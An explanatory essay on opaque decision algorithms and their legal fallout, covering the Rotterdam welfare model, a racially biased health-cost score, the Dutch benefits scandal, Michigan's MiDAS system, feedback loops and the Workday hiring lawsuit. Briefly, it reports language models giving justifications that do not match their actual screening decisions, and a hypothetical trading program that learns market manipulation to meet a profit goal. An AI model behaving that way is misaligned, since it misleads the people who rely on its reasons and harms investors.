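# Black-box algorithms and unintended legal consequences: what risk review, monitoring and human oversight can catch

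## What makes an algorithm a black box, and to whom?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the software a bank uses to turn a loan application into a credit score. Companies and public bodies use algorithms to screen job applicants, score borrowers, select benefit claims for investigation and guide medical care. Many of these systems are black-box models, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out, but those who need to understand the reasons for an output cannot. This lack of insight is called opacity. It becomes a legal matter when an output harms someone, because a rejected applicant will ask for the reasons, and a court will need them to judge whether the rejection was lawful.

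### Written rules and learned scores

Many algorithms are easy to follow. The body mass index divides a person's weight in kilograms by the square of their height in metres, and a clinic might treat anyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses the index as an example of a score that was not learned from data. A patient who weighs 95 kilograms and is 1.75 metres tall scores 31. They can check the calculation on a phone and work out that they would score below 30 if they weighed less than about 92 kilograms. Anyone can see how the rule works, though it may be a poor one because it overstates the risk for tall people.

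A learned score starts from training data, which are records of past cases with known outcomes. The outcome to be predicted is the target, and the pieces of information about each case are the features. Software searches for a formula that links the features to the target across the past cases. The formula then gives each new case a score, often an estimate of how probable the target outcome is. Someone picks a threshold, and the organisation treats cases above it differently from cases below it. In symbols, the output is 1 if r(x) > t and 0 otherwise, where x is the features, r is the learned score and t is the threshold.

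The best threshold for a probability depends on which mistakes matter more. It is one half if a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, and higher if false alarms are worse. A person has to judge how bad each mistake is, because that can't be determined from the training data.

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used scores from a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists obtained and analysed the model, and Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes how it worked. It was trained on past investigations, 12,707 of them according to a story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. It learned to predict whether a case was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and the "yes" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. It used 315 features, from age and language skills to caseworkers' comments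 on a person's appearance. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of up to nine questions, and each new tree corrected for the errors of the trees before it. The software combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The city set its threshold by rank, and on average it investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores each year.

Anyone who opens that model can read each question in it. But there may be up to 4,500 questions, and the score is a sum over all the trees, so no single answer explains why a given person scored near the top. The patient with the body mass index of 31 does not have this problem.

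### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people had tended to treat as one. The main reason to distinguish them is that they have different remedies.

Some algorithms are opaque because their owners choose to keep them secret. Google guards the details of its search ranking partly to keep competitors from copying it and partly to keep websites from gaming it, as Danaher (2016) recounts in *What's happening inside the black box?* In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) give the example of an applicant in Australia who asked how an automated system calculated rent subsidies and was refused because the system was a third party's intellectual property. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* notes, in discussing public-sector software, that even a simple decision tree, which most people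 could follow, remains opaque if its owner treats it as a trade secret.

An algorithm that is no longer secret can still be a black box to people who lack the expertise to understand it. Rotterdam eventually gave Lighthouse Reports its source code and the model, a file that runs in the statistical programming language R. A data scientist can load and test that file, but a welfare recipient without this training would learn nothing from it.

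Complex models can be black boxes even to experts. The developers of a learned model choose its general design and training method, but training sets the numerical values inside it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) explains that access to those values helps little because they interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow how a particular input becomes a particular output. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Google system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies.

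Chesterman (2020) argues in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that a court can order an owner to disclose a secret and can call an expert to interpret technical material, as courts have long done in other fields. Neither step produces a reason that humans can follow when the model is too complex to have one. Rotterdam's 500 trees fall between technical material that an expert can interpret and a model too complex to explain, since an expert can read every part and still struggle to say why one person scored 0.7. Researchers have developed methods to explain such models, and models simple enough not to need them, with mixed success.

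Cobbe and her co-authors add a more mundane source, which they call unwitting opacity. The people who commissioned, built or ran a system never thought to record what they did, so there is no record for a court to order them to disclose.

### Open to one person, closed to another

A system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. In a bank that scores loan applicants, the teller has to know which data to enter and which number to pass on, while the engineer has to know how the system turns the data into that number. The regulator wants evidence that the system complies with discrimination and privacy law, and the applicant may see none of this.

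A company can have access to an algorithm's workings that it withholds from the people the algorithm rates, as happened in the case of Eric Loomis. Before sentencing Loomis for fleeing police and driving a stolen vehicle, a Wisconsin court ordered an assessment with COMPAS, a program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. The vendor, Equivant, regarded the formula as a trade secret. Chesterman reports that neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how the program had reached its scores, yet the judge cited the scores in justifying a six-year prison sentence.

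In Rotterdam the deployer (the organisation that uses a system on people) had far more access because it had built the model itself, with help from the consultancy Accenture. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, by contrast, spent nearly two years acquiring the material, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over so much. Even then the city withheld the training data on privacy grounds, and the journalists got it only because someone had left the records in the code of some charts. Government-backed auditors had also found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

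Official descriptions do not always make an algorithm clear to outsiders. In its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city states that the model did not process age, but Lighthouse Reports found age among the inputs. The city rebuilt the model every year, so both accounts may be right about different versions, but a resident who reads the register cannot check whether they are.

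### Large language models

A large language model is a system trained on vast amounts of text that writes a reply to an instruction. An employer can use one to screen applicants without any training data of its own. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a test of racial bias in résumé screening, told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager, showed them a job posting and a candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. This arrangement is less transparent than 500 decision trees, even though anybody can read the instruction. The instruction states only the task, and the decision on each profile is made inside the model, whose workings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "remain poorly understood".

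Unlike a scoring model, which returns a number, a language model can return any text, including reasons for its decision that are easy to mistake for an explanation of how it was made. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that the models' decisions often didn't match their stated justifications. Numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and when a model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected the choice.

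A fixed scoring formula gives the same applicant the same score every time. A language model can give different answers to identical inputs, although its user can prevent much of this variation. The fourteen-model test used a setting that always picks the most likely next word, to make the answers repeatable. Even repeatable answers depend on the model used. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models assessed the same résumés and reached different final verdicts on 39% of them.

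The supplier can also change the model. In that experiment, GPT-5.1 gave higher average marks than its successor, GPT-5.2. If a supplier replaced one with the other, an employer could see scores fall even though the applicants and the instruction had not changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the resulting loss of understanding "update opacity". Rotterdam's model also changed every year, but the city rebuilt it itself and knew when it had done so.

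Language models can make an algorithm a black box even to the company selling it. The vendor of a hiring tool often runs it on another company's model, which the vendor cannot inspect. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the developers of such models on 100 indicators of openness. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year. Six of the thirteen companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and design.

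### Counting errors

People who cannot see inside a model can still count its outputs. A false positive is a case the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but did not. The false positive rate is false positives divided by all cases that should not have been flagged, and the false negative rate is false negatives divided by all cases that should have been. The base rate is how common the target is in a group, regardless of the model's output.

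When the base rate is low, most of the people a model flags can be flagged wrongly, even if its error rates may sound tolerable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 benefit recipients receive too much money, a base rate of 5%, and a model flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Its false negative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and its false positive rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Of the 135 people flagged, 95, or about 70%, were receiving the right amount.

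In fraud detection, a false positive hurts the individual, who faces an investigation despite having done nothing wrong. In hiring, where the model looks for suitable applicants, a false negative hurts the applicant, who is suitable but gets rejected.

Another measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. In an invented example that the later calculations also use, an employer runs a screening tool on 10,000 applicants a year, 6,000 of them under 40 and 4,000 aged 40 or over. The tool advances 30% of the younger group and 21% of the older group.

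| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Go forward | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 6,000 | 30% | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 40 or over | 4,000 | 21% | 840 | 3,160 |
| All | 10,000 | 26.4% | 2,640 | 7,360 |

The employer can compare the two selection rates without knowing how the tool works, usually by dividing one by the other to get the impact ratio. It cannot calculate error rates from the same table, because it would need to know which applicants were suitable, and it never sees the 7,360 rejected people at work. The nine-point gap might reflect a real difference in base rates for this job, or the tool might be rejecting suitable older applicants more often than suitable younger ones. Lighthouse Reports had the same problem in Rotterdam. It could test whether women scored higher than men, but it had no data on whether investigators found fraud among women more often.

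### Four safeguards

Organisations use four safeguards against problems of this kind, and the terms are easily confused. A risk review assesses, before deployment, whom a system could harm, how, how badly and under which law. For the hiring tool, reviewers would consider whether older applicants might fare worse. Quality assurance checks that the builders coded and connected the system as specified and that it performs as claimed, for instance that it reads every résumé format and applies the intended threshold. Monitoring continually measures a system's inputs, outputs and effects while it is in use, and would produce the 30% and 21% figures. Human oversight means that a person can check, change or stop the system's outputs, such as a recruiter who reads some of the rejected applications and can reinstate an applicant. The hiring tool could pass every quality check and still show the nine-point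 gap, because the specification itself may put older applicants at a disadvantage.

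## How does a model cause harm that nobody intended?

A model can meet its specification and still harm people if its builders specified the wrong target. Builders can also choose inputs that act as proxies for a person's origin, or train the model on past decisions that were unfair. Some organisations let software issue decisions that nobody checks. Once a system is running, its decisions can distort the data that people later use to evaluate it.

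Most of the best-documented cases date from 2013 to 2020. The American health programme and the Dutch benefits office described below used machine learning, while Michigan's unemployment agency used fixed rules.

### The wrong target

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. The industry estimates that tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such learned model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). At the hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

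The programme was meant for the people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for health need. It looked sensible because sicker people generally cost more and insurers already hold the figures. The model did not use race.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and compared Black and White patients with the same score. A score is calibrated for an outcome if people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. This score was roughly calibrated for costs, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But it was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

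The two results can both be true because, among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients costs $1,801 less a year. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat patients. Because Black patients receive less care, their costs are lower, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate their needs.

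To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on each patient's actual health in the year the predictions covered, so this result isn't a forecast of what a better model would achieve. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

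| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which would be a drawback if the programme existed only to save money. Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

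Opacity helped to hide this error but did not cause it. Outsiders seldom see a commercial model's target, inputs and eventual outcomes together, and the researchers describe their access as rare. Even people with full access, however, were checking the wrong thing. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, argues that a conventional validation would have cleared the model because it too would have measured how well the model predicted cost.

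Work on a correction began quickly once someone had compared the scores with patients' health. The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. A much smaller sample can be enough for such a comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, used the same case to test a method for spotting a biased target, and the method worked on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The comparison still requires records of a better measure than cost, and someone has to think of checking them.

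A language model that screens job applicants may have no explicit target to examine, because nobody defines "suitable" as a quantity. In principle, an employer can still follow the health researchers' approach by comparing the model's assessments with an independent measure of the applicants' ability. The model's own explanations are a poor substitute, given the mismatches that Roy and colleagues found.

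### Proxies, and past decisions used as labels

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated parents who received the benefit as fraudsters and demanded repayments that could run to thousands of euros. Chris van Dam, who chaired the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that many of these parents had at most made an administrative mistake. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

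One part of the affair was a machine-learning model that the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, used on applications for childcare and rent benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), describes how it worked. Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. Each month it compared new applications and changes with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as income and the distance between home and nursery, and gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05. Caseworkers then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. New applicants in this group got no money until the check was over, which sometimes took months.

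The training labels were caseworkers' past decisions, so the model could be no fairer than those decisions. Until the end of 2019, caseworkers applied the law very strictly. They could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. In the model, an application with such a slip counted as incorrect, much like a deliberately fraudulent one. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, found that laws and regulations had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes throughout the system.

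Labels like these can also make a model look better than it is. The benefits office used the model to select almost 93,000 applications, and caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of what happened to the people selected. This rate measures how often caseworkers corrected an application, and the model had learned from corrections of the same kind. Although the rate seems impressive for a model that looks for rare errors, we can't tell from it how many of the corrections were fair. The study did not try to judge this, partly because the rules and the available information may have changed since.

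The choice of indicators caused separate harm. One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. Staff included it because a criminal group had recently used people brought over from Bulgaria to collect benefits, and because they believed that foreign applicants made more errors. Staff may not have intended to harm honest foreign applicants, but they deliberately treated applicants differently based on citizenship.

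In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. It only separated citizens from non-citizens, so citizenship served as a crude proxy for entitlement. The authority found that the office could have used less intrusive data and that the distinction was disproportionate to its aim.

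A second indicator, which became known in 2022, measured the age of an applicant's citizen service number. According to the office's documentation, its purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. In its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that this could be linked to nationality. Deleting only the citizenship indicator would have left this second one in place. The ministry also reported in the letter that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected. Part of this pattern can be explained without bias, because households with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry had already conceded that it could not rule out bias.

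In the childcare benefits affair, the model influenced who was exposed to harsh treatment, but the harshness came from the law and the office's procedures. The government has recognised about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected as victims of the affair, though most of the selections concerned rent benefit. The 2024 study also compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that caseworkers had treated the first group more harshly. The comparison is weak for rent benefit, because the rent cases from other checks turned out to be unsuitable. For childcare benefit, it shows how harsh the ordinary procedure was. Among 600 childcare applications selected by the model, 221 applicants failed to answer a request for documents in full, and the office sent only 71 of them a reminder before it cut or stopped the benefit. In the comparison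 group, it reminded 14 out of 197.

This model was fairly simple. Training produced a scorecard with points for each indicator, which an expert could read. The office kept the scorecard from almost everyone else, including the caseworkers, who saw neither the score nor the reason for a selection. A caseworker who noticed many foreign names in the pile would have had no way to find out why.

Opacity mainly delayed the correction. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator. After the benefits office explained it, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. When the data protection authority asked in 2017, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office withdrew that statement in April 2019. By then the office had dropped the indicator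 from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, quotes the data protection authority's chair as saying that the tax authority had put investigators on the wrong track several times.

The problem continued after the model was gone. In 2024 DutchNews reported in *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* that the authority's annual review had found "very little has changed" since parliament's investigation. The review's examples included an algorithm that the student grants agency had used to detect fraud and that the authority called discriminatory.

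### Faulty automation at scale

Software that applies fixed rules, without machine learning, can harm tens of thousands of people. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) applied such rules to unemployment claims. The state introduced it after a recession in which unemployment peaked at 15.3% and the unemployment agency came to owe the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

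From October 2013, MiDAS made fraud findings automatically, whereas the Dutch model only selected cases for a caseworker. The news outlet Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the findings and that the system had automatically added large fines and penalties. The agency then took money from people's wages and tax refunds. It also had the system search six years of past claims, so some people faced accusations about benefits they had received as far back as 2007.

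By August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. An initial state review found that 93% of the cases it examined were wrong, as Michigan Public reported in *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). That figure doesn't measure how many honest claimants the system left alone. In the invented benefit example earlier, about 70% of accusations were false.

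The 93% covers only findings that no human had reviewed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state had at that point confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. The state auditor found a similar pattern in appeals, only 8% of which ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal may well be more likely to be innocent than people who don't, so the appeals figure alone could exaggerate the problem, but the state's own review makes the problem hard to dismiss.

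Software multiplied the damage because it applied the same faulty reasoning to every case, and each accusation took almost no work. A caseworker with a mistaken idea of what counts as fraud would have needed years to accuse as many people, and colleagues might have noticed the mistake.

The false accusations came from fixed rules, which programmers can read, so opacity did not cause them. A clerk with the file could have seen that many of the findings were wrong. But the accused lacked information about their own cases. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Appeals might have alerted the agency to the fault sooner.

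Compensation took much longer. Claimants sued the agency in 2015 (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*). In its first decision, in April 2019, the state's supreme court allowed the lawsuit to proceed but excluded some claimants because of when they had lost their money (State of Michigan, 2022). In the summer of 2022 the court ruled that the remaining plaintiffs were entitled to compensation, and that October the attorney general agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave final approval 15 months later. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI and automation, about 40,000 people were accused without human supervision and about 8,100 were eligible for payment, which averages just under $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees.

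### Feedback

A comparison with good independent data would have revealed the errors described so far. Feedback makes such data harder to get, because a system's decisions determine what people record next.

Predictive policing is the standard example. A police force uses a learned model to forecast where crime will occur, sends patrols there, and feeds the offences they find back into the model. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but because of past patrols, 60 of the 100 recorded offences come from district A and 40 from district B. If the force divides its patrols 60 to 40, and officers find offences in proportion to the time they spend in each district, the next 100 offences will also divide 60 to 40. District A will still appear to have 60% of the crime, however much data the force collects this way. If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with more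 recorded crime, the next 100 offences will all come from district A, raising its share to 160 out of 200, or 80%.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proved with a mathematical model why such loops occur. Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect, since they do not depend on where the patrols are, but cannot remove it. The paper also showed that a police force can prevent the loop by changing the data it feeds into the system, without knowing how the system works inside. In the example, the force could divide each district's recorded offences by the number of patrols there, so that 60 offences from 60 patrols and 40 offences from 40 patrols give the same rate.

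That result comes from a model of policing and does not by itself establish how much harm any city suffered. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites Kristian Lum and William Isaac's work on PredPol, a widely used product that identified predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. The chapter argues that hiring tools trained on past decisions create the same kind of loop.

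The employer in the hiring example could start a feedback loop by retraining its tool every year, with "went forward" as the label for a good applicant. People aged 40 or over made up 40% of the applicants but only 840 of the 2,640 who went forward, or 32%. The new model would learn to reproduce that gap, and would look accurate when the employer compared the model's results with past decisions. Using job performance as the label would only partly help, because the employer has no performance data on the people it rejected. A general-purpose language model does not learn from one employer's decisions by default, so in this example the loop would begin only if the employer or vendor used past results to adjust the model or its instructions.

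Feedback does not always amplify a bias. In the Dutch benefits model, one bias shrank even though the office trained later versions partly on applications that earlier versions had selected. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the citizenship indicator lost influence over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. It probably helped that caseworkers recorded when a selected application turned out to be correct, so selection did not automatically count as proof of an error. It probably also helped that they checked some applications drawn at random, which provided information about people the model would not have selected. Patrol data contain no comparable information if officers record only the offences they find.

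Feedback is the hardest of these mechanisms to detect in an opaque model. In the policing example, an analyst who tests the forecast against new arrests will find that they match, because officers patrolled, and so made arrests, where it predicted crime. To discover the mistake, the analyst also needs records of where the patrols went.

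## Who is liable, and what must an injured person prove?

People harmed by a model can sue the organisation that used it, the vendor that built it, or both. What they must prove depends on the law they sue under. Some laws require proof that someone meant to discriminate or deceive. Others require only proof that a practice put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, or that a product was unsafe. When a model is opaque, intent is much harder to prove than disadvantage, because a disadvantage can show up in the outputs alone.

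### Intent and causation

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that black-box models would break two tests that much of American law depends on. Courts use intent tests to determine what a person was trying to bring about, or why they acted. They use causation tests to determine whether the person's conduct led to the harm and, often, whether a reasonable person could have foreseen it. Courts answer these questions with emails, memos and cross-examination, none of which will reveal why a black-box model did something.

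Bathaee imagines a trading program with access to market data, news and a Twitter account, whose owner tells it only to make a profit. It learns to retweet news stories around the time of its trades and to place orders that it quickly withdraws. One day a share price crashes within seconds and the program makes money. Investors who sue for fraud must prove an intent to deceive, but the owner gave the program a lawful goal and did not expect what happened. In the first criminal conviction for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, the programmer testified for the prosecution that the trader had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", an instruction nobody gives to a program that works out its own strategy.

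In another of Bathaee's examples, a judge relies on a sentencing tool that was trained on racially biased past sentencing decisions and uses postcode as a proxy for race. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a person who claims the government violated their constitutional right to equal protection must show a discriminatory purpose as well as a racial gap. Neither the judge nor the tool has such a purpose. *Davis* is still good law, so Bathaee's argument holds for constitutional claims like this one.

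In private disputes, some courts have avoided the problem by looking at the people behind the software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price during a fault on an exchange. The exchange wanted to undo the trades, arguing that the trader using the program must have known they were a mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known and believed. The program followed fixed rules, so the decision doesn't settle how courts should treat a program that learns its own strategy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer damages for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable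 care but no intent to deceive.

Legal scholars have proposed more general answers. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never simply meant a person's mental state. Courts routinely infer it from conduct, or impute it from one party to another, and could do the same with software. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start instead from the premise that today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. They worry that rules based on intention might therefore shield the use of such programs from liability. They propose treating a program as a source of risk and asking whether the people responsible for it took enough care.

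For causation, the legal treatise that Bathaee cites requires only that the defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred. He therefore probably goes too far when he argues that if even a model's creator cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either. Nobody could have predicted which patients the American health programme's score would miss. But since Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings in 2019, a vendor that uses cost as a proxy for illness can hardly claim that it could not foresee the resulting bias.

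Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. If a model only assists a person, courts would still look mainly at that person's intent and foresight. The claimant would have less to prove if the model acts alone, and the court would consider how transparent the model was, what limits its owner had set and how closely the owner had monitored it.

### Disparate impact

American discrimination law already had a theory, disparate impact, that requires no proof of intent. Under it, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The theory dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate,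 but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices and not simply at the motives for them. In 1991, Congress added the theory to the text of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion that is highly critical of such liability, sets out how a claim proceeds. The claimant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

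A claimant can take the first step without examining how the algorithm works. In the hiring example, the selection rates of 21% and 30% give an impact ratio of 0.70. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, a statistician would calculate how large a gap is likely between groups of this size if age makes no difference. The overall selection rate is 26.4%, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)), or about 0.9 percentage points. The actual gap of nine points is ten times the standard error. American courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard errors as too large to be due to chance.

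A gap can have innocent explanations other than chance, and the claimant must also tie it to a particular practice. This could be very difficult if a tool combines hundreds of features. The 1991 amendments contain an exception that suits black-box models well. A court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

At the second step, an employer that does not know what a score measures will struggle to explain why the job requires it. The employer can still try to show that higher-scoring hires perform better at work. At the third step, opacity is again a problem for the claimant, who must propose a better tool without knowing how the present one works.

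Age claims differ somewhat because they fall under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The employer can defend itself by proving it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity, and there is no third step. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that this part of the Act protects employees but not outside applicants, so an older applicant in the hiring example might have a claim in one state and none in another.

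### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, which raised the question of whether a software company can be liable for hiring decisions.

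Federal discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an agent. According to the complaint, employers had let Workday decide which applicants to reject and which to advance, a traditional part of hiring. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, as Bathaee might have predicted, but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had supported Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The agency relied on its own guidance about algorithms in hiring, which it later deleted.

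In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join the age claim as a collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to enter. Workday had objected that it did not "recommend" applicants, that its customers followed no unified policy, and that the applicants' circumstances differed too much, according to the headings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). It also objected that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected and that notices might have to go to "hundreds of millions" of people, Labor and Employment Law Insights reports. The judge replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from those affected.

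The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for preliminary approval is low because the court reviews the matter more strictly later, once both sides have gathered evidence. Preliminary approval is not a finding about the software. Applicants who had used the platform since 24 September 2020, and were at least 40 at the time, had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release that KCCR carried.

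The case has since grown but is not much closer to an answer on the facts. On 6 March 2026 the court ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of a new version of the complaint, which had added plaintiffs. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". In June the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose a Californian company to the laws of every other state and country.

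The plaintiffs now want to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the disputed decisions. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built these features, using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective.

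A hearing on the request to break up the collective is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If Workday wins, the members would have to sue individually. Few people would pay for experts to analyse a hiring tool over one lost job, and a single applicant's rejections cannot show a difference in selection rates between groups. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

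### Did a model decide at all?

Workday's point about missing scores is a problem for the plaintiffs because applicants cannot see which features an employer has switched on, so even a typical victim of a biased tool may not know that it assessed them. Under a plan filed in the case for notifying potential members, people would first state that they were over 40 when they applied through the platform. An administrator would then check whether the employers had used Workday's AI features. Establishing whether the software had denied each person a recommendation would require the employers' records.

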